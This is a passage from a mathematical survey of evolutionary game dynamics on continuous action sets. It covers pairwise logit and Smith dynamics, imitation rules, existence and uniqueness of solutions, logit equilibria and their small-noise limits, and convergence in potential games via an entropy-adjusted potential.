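The weight w is positive and, by the equality above, symmetric in x and y. In this notation, the condition that inflow equals outflow at x is

∫ w(x, y) (g(y) − g(x)) dy = 0.

Multiplying by g(x), integrating over x and using the symmetry of w gives

−½ ∬ w(x, y) (g(y) − g(x))² dx dy = 0.

This is possible only if g is constant. Since p and ℓ(μ) both integrate to 1, the constant is 1 and p = ℓ(μ), so μ is a logit equilibrium.

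The proof needs bounded payoffs but not continuous ones, so it covers the price market. It uses only the ratio of the two switching rates, so other rules with the same ratio have the same rest points. For example, a player might accept every better candidate and accept a worse one with probability exp(−loss/η). Observing a population at rest would therefore not show which of these rules its members follow. The κ-exponential version of Yoshioka and Tsujimura changes the ratio, so the proof may not apply to it.

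If payoffs stay fixed while a player makes repeated comparisons, the distribution of that player's action converges to the logit choice density, because this is the jump process's only stationary distribution. A player whose choices match the full logit rule may therefore have made many simple comparisons rather than one survey of all actions. This interpretation holds only if payoffs change slowly relative to the rate of comparison.

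Away from rest points, the sizes of the flows show which way players move on balance. The flow from x to y exceeds the flow back exactly when

U(y, μ) − η log p(y) > U(x, μ) − η log p(x).

On balance, players therefore move towards actions with a high payoff after a deduction for crowding. With U(x) = x and η = 0.25, the net flow is from action 0 to action 1 until the density at 1 is about 55 times the density at 0, and it reverses above that ratio. Individual players keep changing actions in equilibrium, at an average rate of 0.31 per unit of time in this example, compared with 1 under the logit dynamic.

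In the contest over a resource, with the parameters used earlier, the only rest point of the pairwise dynamic is again the density 3.54 exp(−3.42x). If everyone starts with aggression 0.8, the mean initially falls at a rate of 0.32 per unit of time, compared with 0.80 under the logit dynamic. The mean also no longer follows an equation of its own, because its rate of change depends on how aggression is distributed among the players. The short proof of convergence for the logit dynamic relied on that equation, and having the same rest point does not guarantee the same stability, so convergence of the pairwise dynamic needs a separate proof.

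The result about rest points also extends to players who consider only some candidates. Yoshioka and Tsujimura suggest multiplying the switching rate by a weight θ(x, y) for how strongly two actions are connected. If θ is symmetric, the flows still cancel at the logit density, and that density remains the only rest density as long as chains of permitted moves connect the whole interval.

Restricting the full logit rule in the same way does change the rest points. Suppose a player at x draws a new action from the logit density on the part of [0, 1] within distance h of x. Let Z(x) be the integral of exp(U(y, μ)/η) over that interval. The flows cancel when the density is proportional to exp(U(x, μ)/η) Z(x), so actions whose neighbours have high payoffs get extra weight. Even if all payoffs are equal, the density at 0 and at 1 is half the density in the middle, because the end points have neighbours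 on one side only. The robot example shows the same distortion with a few actions.

### Players who never accept a worse action

Other pairwise rules leave out the noise. The rate of switching from x to y is then positive if y has a higher payoff than x and zero otherwise. In the best-known example, from M. J. Smith's 1984 work on road traffic, the rate equals the gain in payoff, max(0, U(y, μ) − U(x, μ)). Cheung extended this class of dynamics to a continuum of actions and proved that their rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

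The reason is simple when payoffs are continuous in the action. Let ρ(x, y, μ) be the switching rate, and add up the gains of all players who switch at a given moment:

∫ U(x, μ) (dμ/dt)(dx) = ∬ (U(y, μ) − U(x, μ)) ρ(x, y, μ) dy μ(dx).

No term on the right is negative, because nobody switches at a loss. At a rest point the left side is zero, so almost no player has a better alternative, and by continuity the state is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, nobody moves at a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by switching. Away from Nash equilibrium the total gain is strictly positive. Cheung also established this property, called positive correlation.

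The pairwise logit dynamic lacks this property. Suppose that U(x) = x and every player chooses x = 1, which is a Nash equilibrium. Under Smith's rule, the population stays there. Under the pairwise logit rule with η = 0.25, some players switch to worse actions, and the average payoff initially falls at a rate of 0.046 per unit of time, compared with 0.231 under the full logit rule. In the contest over a resource, all of the infinitely many Nash equilibria are rest points under Smith's rule, but the pairwise logit dynamic has only one rest point.

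Cheung's main convergence results concern two classes of games. In a potential game, payoffs are the gradient of one function of the population state, called the potential. The potential then changes at a rate equal to the sum of gains in the equation above, so it rises until the population reaches the Nash equilibria. Cheung proved global convergence for these games under a general class of dynamics that includes pairwise comparison.

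The other class consists of negative semidefinite games, in which a shift of players towards some actions does not, on average, raise the payoff of those actions relative to the ones they left. For Smith's rule, consider the quantity

Λ(μ) = ½ ∬ max(0, U(y, μ) − U(x, μ))² dy μ(dx),

which averages the squared gains still open to the players. It is zero only at Nash equilibria, and it falls for two reasons. A player who switches to a better action has smaller gains left than before. In addition, the switching itself changes payoffs, and in a negative semidefinite game this does not increase Λ. Both effects can be read off by differentiating Λ along a solution, so Λ is a Lyapunov function.

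Anderson and colleagues recover Cheung's theorem for negative semidefinite games from a more general theory. They require the switching rate to depend on the current action only through the payoff difference, a condition called impartiality. Without it, a player might move to a better action that is easier to leave than the old one, and the first reason Λ falls would no longer hold. They also require payoffs to be weakly continuous and smooth in the population state, which excludes the price market.

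Convergence in these theorems is weak, and it can fail in total variation. Take U(x) = x again, and suppose that players accept every better candidate and no worse one, which is the small-noise limit of the pairwise logit rule. Players below x move above it at rate 1 − x, so the share below x at time t is the initial share times exp(−(1 − x)t). The population therefore converges weakly to the point mass at 1. But if the initial distribution has a density, no player is ever at exactly 1, so the total variation distance to the limit stays at 2.

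This example also shows how slow search by single comparisons can be. From a uniform start, the average payoff falls short of 1 by

(t − 1 + e^(−t)) / t²,

which is about 1/t for large t. At time 10, the shortfall is 0.09. Under exact best response it would be 0.5e^(−10), or about 0.00002. The better a player's action already is, the longer the wait for a candidate that improves on it. Smith's rule is slower still, with a shortfall of order 1/√t, because players also respond less to small gains. These rates are for a game with one best action at the edge of the interval, and a wide set of nearly optimal actions would be easier to find.

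In the models so far, the time between revisions is exponentially distributed. Kara, Martins and Arcak (2022), in *Population Games With Erlang Clocks*, drop this assumption for noise-free comparison with finitely many actions. In their model, a player has to complete m tasks in a row, each taking an exponentially distributed time, before revising. For example, a driver has to finish a trip before choosing another route. They prove that the population still converges to the Nash equilibria in every potential game, for any m. For negative semidefinite games, they need further conditions.

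### Imitation with the same S-shaped rule

A player can also apply the pairwise logit probability to a candidate taken from another player. This is the Fermi rule, named after a function of the same shape in physics. The revising player picks a random member of the population, sees that member's action y, and copies it with probability a(x, y, μ). The measure over candidates is now μ instead of length, and the density form of the dynamic is

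dp(x)/dt = p(x) ∫ tanh((U(x, μ) − U(z, μ))/(2η)) p(z) dz.

The function tanh is S-shaped, rises from −1 to 1, and is zero at zero. It appears because the probability that a player at z copies x, minus the probability that a player at x copies z, equals tanh(d/(2η)), where d is the payoff at x minus the payoff at z.

When noise is large, tanh is nearly linear over the relevant range, and the equation becomes the replicator dynamic with its speed multiplied by 1/(2η). When noise is very small, an action's growth rate is the share of players with lower payoffs minus the share with higher payoffs. At every noise level, actions with higher payoffs have higher growth rates. *Imitative dynamics for games with continuous strategy space* (Cheung, 2016) uses this kind of condition, called payoff monotonicity, to define a broad class of imitative dynamics that includes the replicator dynamic.

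The rest points here do not depend on the noise level η, because the copying errors in the two directions cancel when two actions have equal payoffs. They are the states in which almost all players earn the same payoff. As under the replicator dynamic, they include every Nash equilibrium and every state in which all players take the same action. Under the pairwise logit rule, which draws candidates uniformly, noise instead spreads players over the whole interval.

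Mixed rules fall between the two. Suppose that a share ε of candidates come from a uniform draw and the rest from the population, and that players accept them with the pairwise logit probability. If payoffs do not depend on the state, the flows again cancel pair by pair, now at the density for which

p(x) / (ε + (1 − ε)p(x)) is proportional to exp(U(x)/η).

For ε = 1 this is the logit choice density. With U(x) = x and η = 0.25, the average payoff at rest is 0.77 for ε = 1, 0.91 for ε = 0.5 and 0.99 for ε = 0.1. More imitation (smaller ε) brings the population closer to the best action at the same noise level, because popular actions are more often drawn as candidates.

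## Existence of solutions and rest points

The calculations so far assumed that each equation has exactly one solution from every starting state and that logit equilibria exist. Both assumptions need proof. For example, the equation dy/dt = 2√y has two solutions that start at 0, y = 0 and y = t², because its right-hand side is infinitely steep there. With a continuum of actions, one must also check that a solution remains a population state, with no negative shares and a total of 1. Lahkar and Riedel proved both assumptions for the logit dynamic. Yoshioka and Tsujimura adapted the argument about solutions for the pairwise dynamic.

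### One solution from every starting state

Two assumptions about payoffs are enough. Payoffs are bounded, and there is a constant K such that

|U(x, μ) − U(x, ν)| ≤ K‖μ − ν‖

for every action x and all μ and ν, where ‖·‖ is total variation. K measures how strongly the payoff of a fixed action responds to what the others do. Lahkar and Riedel show that K = 4 works in the price market. When payoffs satisfy such a condition in the weak distance, boundedness comes for free. As *Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games* (2025) points out, the largest payoff is then a weakly continuous function on a weakly compact set of states, so it has a finite maximum.

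Yoshioka and Tsujimura also require payoffs to be Lipschitz in the player's own action. Their angler payoff, √x − (1 + m)x/2, violates this because √x is infinitely steep at x = 0. Existence still holds, since their proof compares payoffs at the same action in two different states and therefore needs only the condition with K. The proof also covers the price market, where payoffs jump, for the same reason.

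Both dynamics have the form

dμ/dt = G(μ) − μ,

where G turns population states into population states. In the logit dynamic G(μ) is L(μ). In the pairwise dynamic, G(μ) is the distribution that would result if every player revised once at the same moment, counting those who turn their candidate down and stay put.

The main step is to show that G does not respond too sharply to the state. For the logit dynamic, suppose the state changes from μ to ν. The payoff of action x then changes by some amount w(x), whose size is at most K‖μ − ν‖. Let payoffs move in a straight line from their old to their new values as s goes from 0 to 1. The logit density q_s along the way changes at the rate

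dq_s(x)/ds = q_s(x)(w(x) − w̄_s)/η,

where w̄_s is the average of w under q_s. The integral of the absolute value over x is the mean absolute deviation of w divided by η. That deviation cannot exceed the standard deviation of w, which in turn cannot exceed the largest absolute value of w. Hence

‖L(μ) − L(ν)‖ ≤ (K/η)‖μ − ν‖.

In the pairwise dynamic, the acceptance probability is an S-shaped function of the payoff difference, with slope at most 1/(4η). Changing the state from μ to ν changes the payoff difference between two actions by at most 2K‖μ − ν‖, so it changes each acceptance probability by at most K‖μ − ν‖/(2η).

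Given such bounds, the Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees solutions to equations on a complete vector space. Population states do not form a vector space, because half a state, or the difference between two states, is not a state. The proof therefore extends the equation to signed measures, which can assign negative values to some sets and form a complete vector space under the total variation norm. An average payoff ∫ f(x, y) μ(dy) extends immediately, because the integral is also defined for signed measures.

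A further difficulty arises far from the population states. The right-hand side V(μ) = G(μ) − μ grows without limit there, and payoffs that depend on the state in a nonlinear way may respond more and more steeply. Lahkar and Riedel deal with this by damping the equation. They replace V with

Ṽ(μ) = max(2 − ‖μ‖, 0) V(μ).

Every population state has norm 1, so the factor equals 1 there and leaves the dynamics unchanged. At norm 2 or more, the factor is 0 and all motion stops. The assumptions on payoffs therefore need to hold only for signed measures of norm at most 2.

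For the logit dynamic, the check that Ṽ is Lipschitz has three cases. If μ and ν both have norm 2 or more, Ṽ is zero at both. If only ν has norm below 2, then ‖V(ν)‖ is at most 1 + ‖ν‖, which is less than 3, so

‖Ṽ(ν)‖ ≤ 3(2 − ‖ν‖) ≤ 3(‖μ‖ − ‖ν‖) ≤ 3‖μ − ν‖.

If μ and ν both have norm below 2, the change in Ṽ is at most 2‖V(μ) − V(ν)‖ + 3‖μ − ν‖, and V is Lipschitz with constant 1 + K/η. Ṽ is therefore Lipschitz on the whole space with constant 5 + 2K/η. Yoshioka and Tsujimura go through the same cases for the pairwise dynamic, with 4 in place of 3.

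The Picard–Lindelöf theorem now gives exactly one solution of the damped equation from every initial state. To prove it, one guesses a path, substitutes it into the right-hand side, integrates to get a new path, and repeats. Over a short enough time interval, each round at least halves the distance between successive paths, so they converge. The Lipschitz constant is the same everywhere, so the argument can be repeated from the end of each interval over another of the same length, which extends the solution to all future times.

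It remains to return to population states. One way is to compute the guesses from the integrated form of the undamped equation:

μₙ₊₁(t) = e^(−t) μ(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) G(μₙ(s)) ds.

The weights on the right add up to 1, so if μₙ is a population state at every moment, μₙ₊₁ is an average of population states and therefore also a population state. The limit in total variation is a population state too. This limit solves the original equation, and since the damping factor is 1 along it, it also solves the damped equation. The damped equation has only one solution, so the limit is that solution.

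The bound K/η holds because the entropy penalty is strongly convex, which limits how fast the optimal choice can change as payoffs change. Lahkar and colleagues prove the same basic results for other strongly convex penalties. *Perturbed Bayesian Best Response Dynamic in Continuum Games* (Mukherjee and Roy, 2024) extends them to players with private information.

### How fast two solutions can separate

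Two populations that start close together remain close for a while. In the logit dynamic, subtracting the integrated equations of two solutions and applying Gronwall's lemma, a standard tool for such inequalities, gives

‖μ(t) − ν(t)‖ ≤ e^((K/η − 1)t) ‖μ(0) − ν(0)‖.

For the pairwise dynamic, we can match the players of the two populations so that as many pairs as possible have the same action, and offer both members of a pair the same candidates. Pairs with equal actions then separate only because payoffs, and hence acceptance probabilities, differ between the populations. The total variation distance therefore grows at a rate of at most K/η times itself, so at time t it is at most e^(Kt/η) ‖μ(0) − ν(0)‖.

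Solutions cannot merge in finite time either, because the same Lipschitz bounds limit how fast they can approach each other. A population that is not at a logit equilibrium can therefore reach one only as time goes to infinity. Under exact best response, by contrast, mean aggression in the contest reached its equilibrium value in finite time.

If everyone in one population charges 0.80 and everyone in another charges 0.81, their total variation distance is 2, the maximum, so the bounds are uninformative. Such cases need a bound in the weak distance. Perkins and Leslie prove that the logit map is Lipschitz in that distance too if payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz in everyone's actions. The argument from the integrated equation then works as before, so two populations with slightly different actions stay close over any fixed period.

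All these bounds get worse as η falls, because a logit player with little noise reacts strongly to small payoff differences. The published constants are larger than they need to be. Yoshioka and Tsujimura bound the change in the acceptance probability by a multiple of exp(2Ū/η)/η, where Ū is the largest payoff in absolute value. With Ū = 1/2 and η = 0.01, one of the noise levels in their fishing model, the exponential alone exceeds 10⁴³. The exponential appears because their estimate drops the denominators of two fractions. Using the slope of the S-shaped curve instead gives K/(2η), which is 50K at that noise level.

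Growth of order 1/η is real, however. Consider a coordination game with payoff

U(x, μ) = x(m − 1/2),

where m is the mean action. High actions pay if the mean is above 1/2, and low actions pay if it is below. The logit density is proportional to exp(kx) with k = (m − 1/2)/η, so the mean again follows dm/dt = M(k) − m, with the function M from the contest. Near k = 0, M(k) is about 1/2 + k/12, where 1/12 is the variance of the uniform distribution. A small gap between m and 1/2 therefore grows at the rate 1/(12η) − 1. This is 0.67 for η = 0.05 and 15.7 for η = 0.005. Here K is 1/2, so the general bound allows rates of 9 and 99. It is too high by a factor of six or more, but it has the right order in η.

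The sensitivity also affects computation. Yoshioka and Tsujimura prove that, for smooth enough payoffs, dividing the action interval into N cells gives an error at any fixed time that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. But the factor multiplying 1/N grows exponentially with time, and it grows faster when η is smaller. So the theorem does not guarantee that a computed path at low noise shows the right long-run behaviour.

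The theorem guarantees that the population's path is well defined for all future time, but not that it converges. The path may cycle forever, as Lahkar and Riedel conjecture for the price market. Solutions depend continuously on the initial state at every finite time, but this continuity need not hold in the long run. In the coordination game with η = 0.05, suppose one population starts from the density 1 + 0.012(x − 1/2) and another from 1 − 0.012(x − 1/2). Their initial means are 0.501 and 0.499, and the total variation distance between them is 0.006. The first population ends with a mean of 0.863 and the second with a mean of 0.137, and the total variation distance between them grows to about 1.9.

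### Why a logit equilibrium exists

A logit equilibrium is a population state μ that satisfies μ = L(μ). A continuous function from [0,1] to itself must meet the diagonal, so it has a fixed point. Schauder's theorem extends this result to infinitely many dimensions by showing that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. The set of population states is convex because a mixture of two distributions is a distribution. It is compact only in the weak topology, so Lahkar and Riedel apply the theorem in that topology. They must then show that L is weakly continuous.

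Suppose that μₙ converges weakly to μ and that the payoff U(x, μₙ) converges to U(x, μ) at almost every action x. Payoffs are bounded, so the integral of exp(U(x, μₙ)/η) over any interval converges. The logit densities then converge at almost every action. Because they share a common bound, L(μₙ) converges to L(μ) in total variation, which is stronger than the weak convergence assumed for the population states.

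The words "almost every" extend the result to the price market, where the payoff is not weakly continuous. In the earlier example, where everyone cuts the price from 0.8 to 0.8 − ε, only the profit at 0.8 fails to converge as ε goes to 0. In general, convergence can fail only at prices that a positive share of sellers charge in the limiting state. There are at most countably many such prices, so they have total length zero and do not affect the logit density. The price market therefore has a logit equilibrium at every noise level.

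Perkins and Leslie give a different proof that works entirely in total variation and covers games with several players. Let R be the largest gap between payoffs. If payoffs change by at most C per unit of x, every logit density lies between exp(−R/η) and exp(R/η), and its slope is at most (C/η)exp(R/η). Densities that share these bounds form a compact set in total variation because they cannot oscillate arbitrarily fast or concentrate at a point. The logit map is continuous and sends every state into this set, so Schauder's theorem applies again. The set does not depend on the initial state, which makes it useful for proving convergence. However, the set grows quickly as η falls, and the proof does not cover discontinuous payoffs.

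Neither proof gives the number or location of the equilibria. In the coordination game, the equilibrium means solve m = M((m − 1/2)/η), which has one solution for η ≥ 1/12 and three for smaller η. At η = 0.05, they are 0.137, 0.5 and 0.863.

### Small noise and Nash equilibrium

As η goes to zero, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria. Take noise levels ηₙ that go to zero and a logit equilibrium μₙ for each. By weak compactness, some subsequence converges weakly to a state μ*. If payoffs are jointly continuous in the action and the state, with the weak topology on states, then μ* is a Nash equilibrium.

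Suppose it is not. Then some action x in the support of μ* earns less than some other action y. By continuity, there are short intervals A around x and B around y, and an ε > 0, such that for large n every action in B earns at least ε more in state μₙ than every action in A. Since μₙ is a logit equilibrium, its shares are integrals of the logit density, and the normalising factor cancels in their ratio:

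μₙ(B)/μₙ(A) = ∫_B exp(U(z, μₙ)/ηₙ) dz / ∫_A exp(U(z, μₙ)/ηₙ) dz ≥ exp(ε/ηₙ) |B|/|A|,

where |A| and |B| are the lengths of the intervals. With ε = 0.1, ηₙ = 0.01 and intervals of equal length, B already holds 22,000 times as many players as A. As ηₙ goes to zero the ratio goes to infinity, so the share in A goes to zero. Then μ* puts no players in A, which contradicts the choice of x in the support.

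The proof uses an interval of good actions around y. If a single action earned 1 and every other action x earned −x, everyone would play that single action in the only Nash equilibrium, but the logit equilibria would converge to the point mass at 0. The proof also depends on the exponential, since the corresponding ratio stays bounded under some heavy-tailed noise.

Lahkar and Riedel's proof has a gap because they apply the theorem to the price market, where its continuity assumption fails. An undercutting argument closes the gap. Suppose that half the buyers compare two prices, and that the limit μ* had a share c of sellers at a single price z > 0. At small noise, nearly c of the sellers would then charge prices in a short interval around z. The more expensive half of them would lose the comparing buyers who also see one of the cheaper half. Each would serve about c/2 fewer buyers than a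 seller just below the interval, and earn about zc/2 less. By the same exponential ratio, their share would have to go to zero, which contradicts its staying near c/2. A concentration at price 0 is also impossible, because sellers charging near 1 earn about 1/2 or more, while those charging near 0 earn almost nothing.

Thus, in the limit, no positive share of sellers charges the same price. Profits then converge uniformly over prices, and the general proof applies. The market's only Nash equilibrium has prices from 1/3 to 1, with a share 3/2 − 1/(2x) of sellers at or below price x, and every seller earns 1/2. Because this equilibrium is the only possible limit, the whole family of logit equilibria converges to it as η goes to zero.

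A Nash equilibrium need not be the limit of any logit equilibria, so the converse of the theorem is false. One reason is that players can be indifferent among their actions. In the continuous matching pennies of Perkins and Leslie, two players choose x and y in [0,1], and one wins (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) from the other. Both players are indifferent whenever each has a mean action of 1/2, so there are infinitely many Nash equilibria. At every noise level, both players choose uniformly in the only logit equilibrium, so no other Nash equilibrium is a limit. The coordination game, like the contest over a resource, has infinitely many Nash equilibria in which all actions earn the same payoff, and only one of these is a limit.

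Some Nash equilibria also require that nobody makes a mistake. Let the payoff be (1 − x)(1 − m). If everyone plays 1, all actions earn 0, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the mean action m falls below 1, lower actions earn more. Logit players always make some mistakes, so m is below 1, the logit density slopes downwards and its mean is below 1/2. As η goes to zero, the logit equilibria converge to the point mass at 0, where everyone earns 1.

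### Large noise

The bound ‖L(μ) − L(ν)‖ ≤ (K/η)‖μ − ν‖ has another use. If η > K, the logit map is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction of a complete space has exactly one fixed point, so the logit equilibrium exists and is unique. This argument needs no weak continuity. Taking the equilibrium μ̂ as one of the two solutions in the separation bound gives

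‖μ(t) − μ̂‖ ≤ e^(−(1 − K/η)t) ‖μ(0) − μ̂‖.

Every solution of the logit dynamic thus converges to μ̂ in total variation, at an exponential rate that approaches 1 as η grows. When η = 2K, the distance to μ̂ at least halves every 1.4 units of time.

A similar result holds for the pairwise dynamic. In the matching of two populations, both members of a pair see the same candidate, and each accepts it with probability at least

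α = 1/(1 + exp(R/η)),

where R is now the largest payoff gap in any state. If one random number decides both acceptances, a pair with different actions ends up with equal actions at a rate of at least α. The distance between two solutions therefore shrinks at a rate of at least α − K/η. This is positive when the noise is large enough, since α then approaches 1/2 and K/η approaches 0. In the coordination game, the pairwise guarantee requires η above about 1.25, compared with 0.5 for the logit dynamic.

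These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. The logit dynamic converges in the coordination game for every η ≥ 1/12. It converges in the contest over a resource at every noise level, because crowding lowers payoffs there. The condition η > K is most useful when players hardly affect one another. If payoffs do not depend on the state, K is zero and the dynamic converges at any noise level. If K is as large as the payoff gap R, the result applies only when noise keeps the logit density within a factor of e of the uniform density. A population this close to uniform gives little information about the game's Nash equilibria.

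### Comparison with finitely many actions

*On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games* contains two theorems for finite action sets, one for large noise and one for small noise. The large-noise theorem holds for every game with Lipschitz payoffs that are smooth in the interior. Above some noise level, one logit equilibrium attracts all solutions exponentially fast, and a noise level η above the Lipschitz constant K of the payoffs is enough for global convergence. The large-noise theorem extends to a continuum of actions because the bound K/η does not depend on the number of actions.

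The small-noise theorem concerns strict Nash equilibria, in which everyone plays one action and every other action earns strictly less. For small enough η, each strict equilibrium has a logit equilibrium near it that attracts all nearby solutions and converges to the strict equilibrium as η goes to zero. A game with several strict equilibria therefore has several stable states at low noise, but it has only one at high noise. In the coordination game, the number of stable states changes at η = 1/4 when players have only the actions 0 and 1, and at η = 1/12 when they have the whole interval. The second value is lower because players who can choose intermediate actions spread out less, so the mean responds less to a change in payoffs. In one version of rock–paper–scissors with three strict equilibria, the population settles near one of them at η = 0.2, can circle indefinitely at η = 0.5, and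 settles on equal shares at η = 1.

The small-noise theorem does not carry over to a continuum. Suppose that the payoff is

U(x, μ) = −(x − b(m))², with b(m) = 3m² − 2m³,

so that each player wants to match a target b(m) that depends on the mean. If everyone plays 1/2, the target is 1/2 and any other action earns strictly less, so this is a strict Nash equilibrium. By symmetry, there is a logit equilibrium with mean 1/2 at every noise level, and it converges weakly to the point mass at 1/2 as η goes to zero. But b has slope 1.5 at 1/2. If the mean rises to 0.51, the target rises to about 0.515, and players who revise at low noise choose actions close to that. The gap between the mean and 1/2 then grows at a rate of about 0.5, however small the noise. The strict equilibrium is a limit of logit equilibria, but these are all unstable at low noise. Oechssler and Riedel's strict equilibrium that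 is unstable under the replicator dynamic is a similar case.

The finite theorem does apply to this game on a grid that contains 1/2. If neighbouring actions are h apart, 1/2 remains the best response until the mean has moved by about h/3, so players with very little noise ignore small disturbances. Linearising the equation for the mean shows that the equilibrium is stable only if η is below about 0.38h². This threshold is 0.000038 for a grid of 101 actions and goes to zero as the grid gets finer.

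## Convergence in potential games

Strong noise makes the logit dynamic converge in any game with Lipschitz payoffs. At lower noise levels, convergence depends on how players affect one another. The easiest case is a potential game, where payoffs are the gradient of a potential F. This means that if ν describes a shift of players between actions and ε is small, then

F(μ + εν) = F(μ) + ε ∫ U(x, μ) ν(dx) + terms smaller than ε.

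When a small share ε of the players moves from x to y, F changes by about ε(U(y, μ) − U(x, μ)), which is what those players gain in total.

A potential exists when an extra player at y changes the payoff of x by as much as an extra player at x changes the payoff of y. Payoff terms that are the same for every action do not matter, because they do not affect comparisons between actions. If players meet in random pairs and f(x, y) = f(y, x), the potential is half the average payoff. The contest over a resource has the potential m/2 − m², where m is the mean action, and the coordination game has m²/2 − m/2. The price market has no potential, because a cheaper seller takes buyers from more expensive sellers but loses none to them.

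### A shared fishing ground

Suppose that x is the effort of a fisher on a common ground. The catch per unit of effort is 1 − m, since a heavily fished ground yields less, and effort costs 0.2 per unit. The payoff and the potential are

U(x, μ) = x(0.8 − m) and F(μ) = 0.8m − m²/2.

The potential is highest at the Nash equilibrium, m = 0.8, where everybody earns zero. The average payoff in the population is m(0.8 − m), which reaches its maximum of 0.16 at m = 0.4. The potential can therefore increase without the population becoming better off.

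One more unit of effort reduces the other fishers' catch by m, so suppose each fisher pays a tax of m per unit of effort. The payoff becomes x(0.8 − 2m), and the potential becomes 0.8m − m², which equals the average payoff before tax. Fishers who revise for their own gain now also raise the total payoff before tax. At η = 0.05, the tax lowers mean effort in the logit equilibrium from 0.68 to 0.42 and raises the average payoff before tax from 0.081 to 0.159. Lahkar and colleagues cite work by Lahkar and Saptarshi Mukherjee that uses the logit dynamic to study how to bring about efficient outcomes in a public goods game.

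Engineers use the same idea to coordinate machines. Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie (2017) study such control problems in *Mixed-strategy learning with continuous action sets*. An earlier version of their paper, *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets*, describes a payoff rule that produces a potential game. Each machine's payoff is the difference in the whole system's performance between taking its action and taking a fixed baseline action. Their examples of continuous actions include the transmission power of mobile phones and the timing of electricity use.

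### The entropy-adjusted potential

Noise can push a population away from the maximum of F, so F itself need not rise. The quantity that does rise is the entropy-adjusted potential,

Φ(μ) = F(μ) + ηH(p).

Its gradient, up to a constant, is what Lahkar and colleagues call the virtual payoff,

v(x) = U(x, μ) − η log p(x).

This is the payoff minus the deduction for crowding, the same quantity that determined the direction of net flows in the pairwise dynamic. It is constant over [0,1] exactly when p is proportional to exp(U(x, μ)/η), that is, at a logit equilibrium.

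Along the logit dynamic, Φ changes at the rate ∫ v(x)(ℓ(x) − p(x)) dx, where ℓ is short for the logit choice density at the current state. By the definition of that density, U(x, μ) equals η log ℓ(x) plus a constant. The constant drops out because ℓ and p both integrate to 1, which leaves

dΦ/dt = η ∫ (log ℓ(x) − log p(x)) (ℓ(x) − p(x)) dx.

The two factors always have the same sign, since the logarithm is an increasing function. The rate is therefore positive unless p = ℓ. Multiplying out the product gives

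dΦ/dt = η (D(ℓ‖p) + D(p‖ℓ)),

so Φ rises faster the further the current state is from its logit choice, measured by relative entropy in both directions.

Suppose the untaxed fishers start with efforts spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.85. Their mean effort is 0.8, so the potential F starts at its maximum of 0.32 and falls to 0.313 at the logit equilibrium. But ηH rises from −0.115 to −0.010, so Φ increases from 0.205 to 0.303.

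### From a rising function to convergence

In *The logit dynamic for games with continuous strategy sets*, Lahkar and Riedel use Φ to prove that the logit dynamic converges to logit equilibria in potential games. Convergence is in total variation, and their theorem requires an initial state with a bounded density.

Φ converges along every path because F is bounded and entropy on [0,1] is at most 0. But the state itself need not converge. For example, its density could develop finer and finer waves, which have no limit in total variation.

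If payoffs are Lipschitz in the action, the compact set that Perkins and Leslie use in their existence proof excludes such paths. It consists of the densities that lie between 1/D and D and have slope at most D, where D is large enough that the set contains every logit density. The logit dynamic moves the population towards a member of this set, and the set is convex, so a path that starts in it stays there.

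The path must then come arbitrarily close to some state μ* again and again. Because Φ is continuous on the compact set, its value at every such state equals its limit along the path. A solution that starts at μ* passes only through such states, so Φ is constant along it. But Φ strictly increases along any solution that does not start at a logit equilibrium, so μ* is a logit equilibrium.

The two notions of closeness also agree on the compact set, because weak convergence there implies convergence in total variation. If two densities in the set differ by ε at some action, they differ by at least ε/2 over an interval of length ε/(2D), since their slopes are at most D. A continuous function concentrated on that interval then has different integrals under the two densities.

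The condition on the initial density keeps entropy finite. If everybody starts at one action, the point mass there never quite disappears, so Φ is −∞ at all times. Such populations nevertheless converge when payoffs are Lipschitz in the action and the state. To see this, leave out the players who have not yet revised and let σ(t) be the distribution of the rest. It has a density in the compact set as soon as t > 0, and it satisfies

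dσ/dt = (L(μ) − σ)/(1 − e^(−t)).

Perkins and Leslie note that the total variation distance between σ and μ is at most 2e^(−t), so σ almost follows the logit dynamic after an initial period. Φ(σ) can fall, but only at a rate of order e^(−t), so its total decrease is finite. Φ(σ) still converges, and the argument about limit states applies to σ and hence to μ.

The Lyapunov argument also supports a learning algorithm for finitely many players who use mixed strategies. In *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets*, each player keeps an estimate of each action's payoff. After every round, the player updates these estimates, draws an action from the resulting logit density, and moves their mixed strategy a small step towards that action. The player needs to know what each action would have earned in that round, but not what the other players did. The strategies change more slowly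 than the estimates, so in the long run they follow the logit dynamic with small random errors.

The theorem for this algorithm assumes that payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz, and that the connected components of the set of logit equilibria are isolated from one another. Play then converges to one component with probability 1. Without isolation, random errors might carry play along a chain of equilibria, even though Φ rises between errors. Sard's theorem usually excludes this when there are finitely many actions, but its known extension to infinite dimensions does not apply here.

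### The same function for pairwise updating

The pairwise logit dynamic of Yoshioka and Tsujimura has the same rest points as the logit dynamic, and in potential games it has the same Lyapunov function. The proof below is derived from their equation, not quoted from the literature.

The net flow of players from y to x is a(y, x, μ)p(y) − a(x, y, μ)p(x), and each unit of this flow changes Φ by v(x) − v(y). Adding up over all pairs of actions gives

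dΦ/dt = ½ ∬ (v(x) − v(y)) (a(y, x, μ)p(y) − a(x, y, μ)p(x)) dx dy.

The factor ½ corrects for the double integral counting each pair of actions twice. On balance, players move from the action with the lower virtual payoff to the one with the higher, so both factors in the integrand have the same sign and no pair contributes negatively. The integral is zero only if v is constant, which again means a logit equilibrium.

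A change of notation shows how close the two dynamics are. With g = p/ℓ, the rate becomes

dΦ/dt = (η/2) ∬ w(x, y) (log g(y) − log g(x)) (g(y) − g(x)) dx dy,

where w(x, y) = ℓ(x)ℓ(y)/(ℓ(x) + ℓ(y)). The formula also holds for the logit dynamic, with w(x, y) = ℓ(x)ℓ(y). Since ℓ(x) + ℓ(y) is at most twice the maximum of ℓ, Φ rises under pairwise updating at least 1/(2 max ℓ) times as fast as it would under the logit dynamic from the same state. If the untaxed fishers start from the uniform density, Φ initially rises at a rate of 0.041 under pairwise updating and 0.101 under the logit dynamic.

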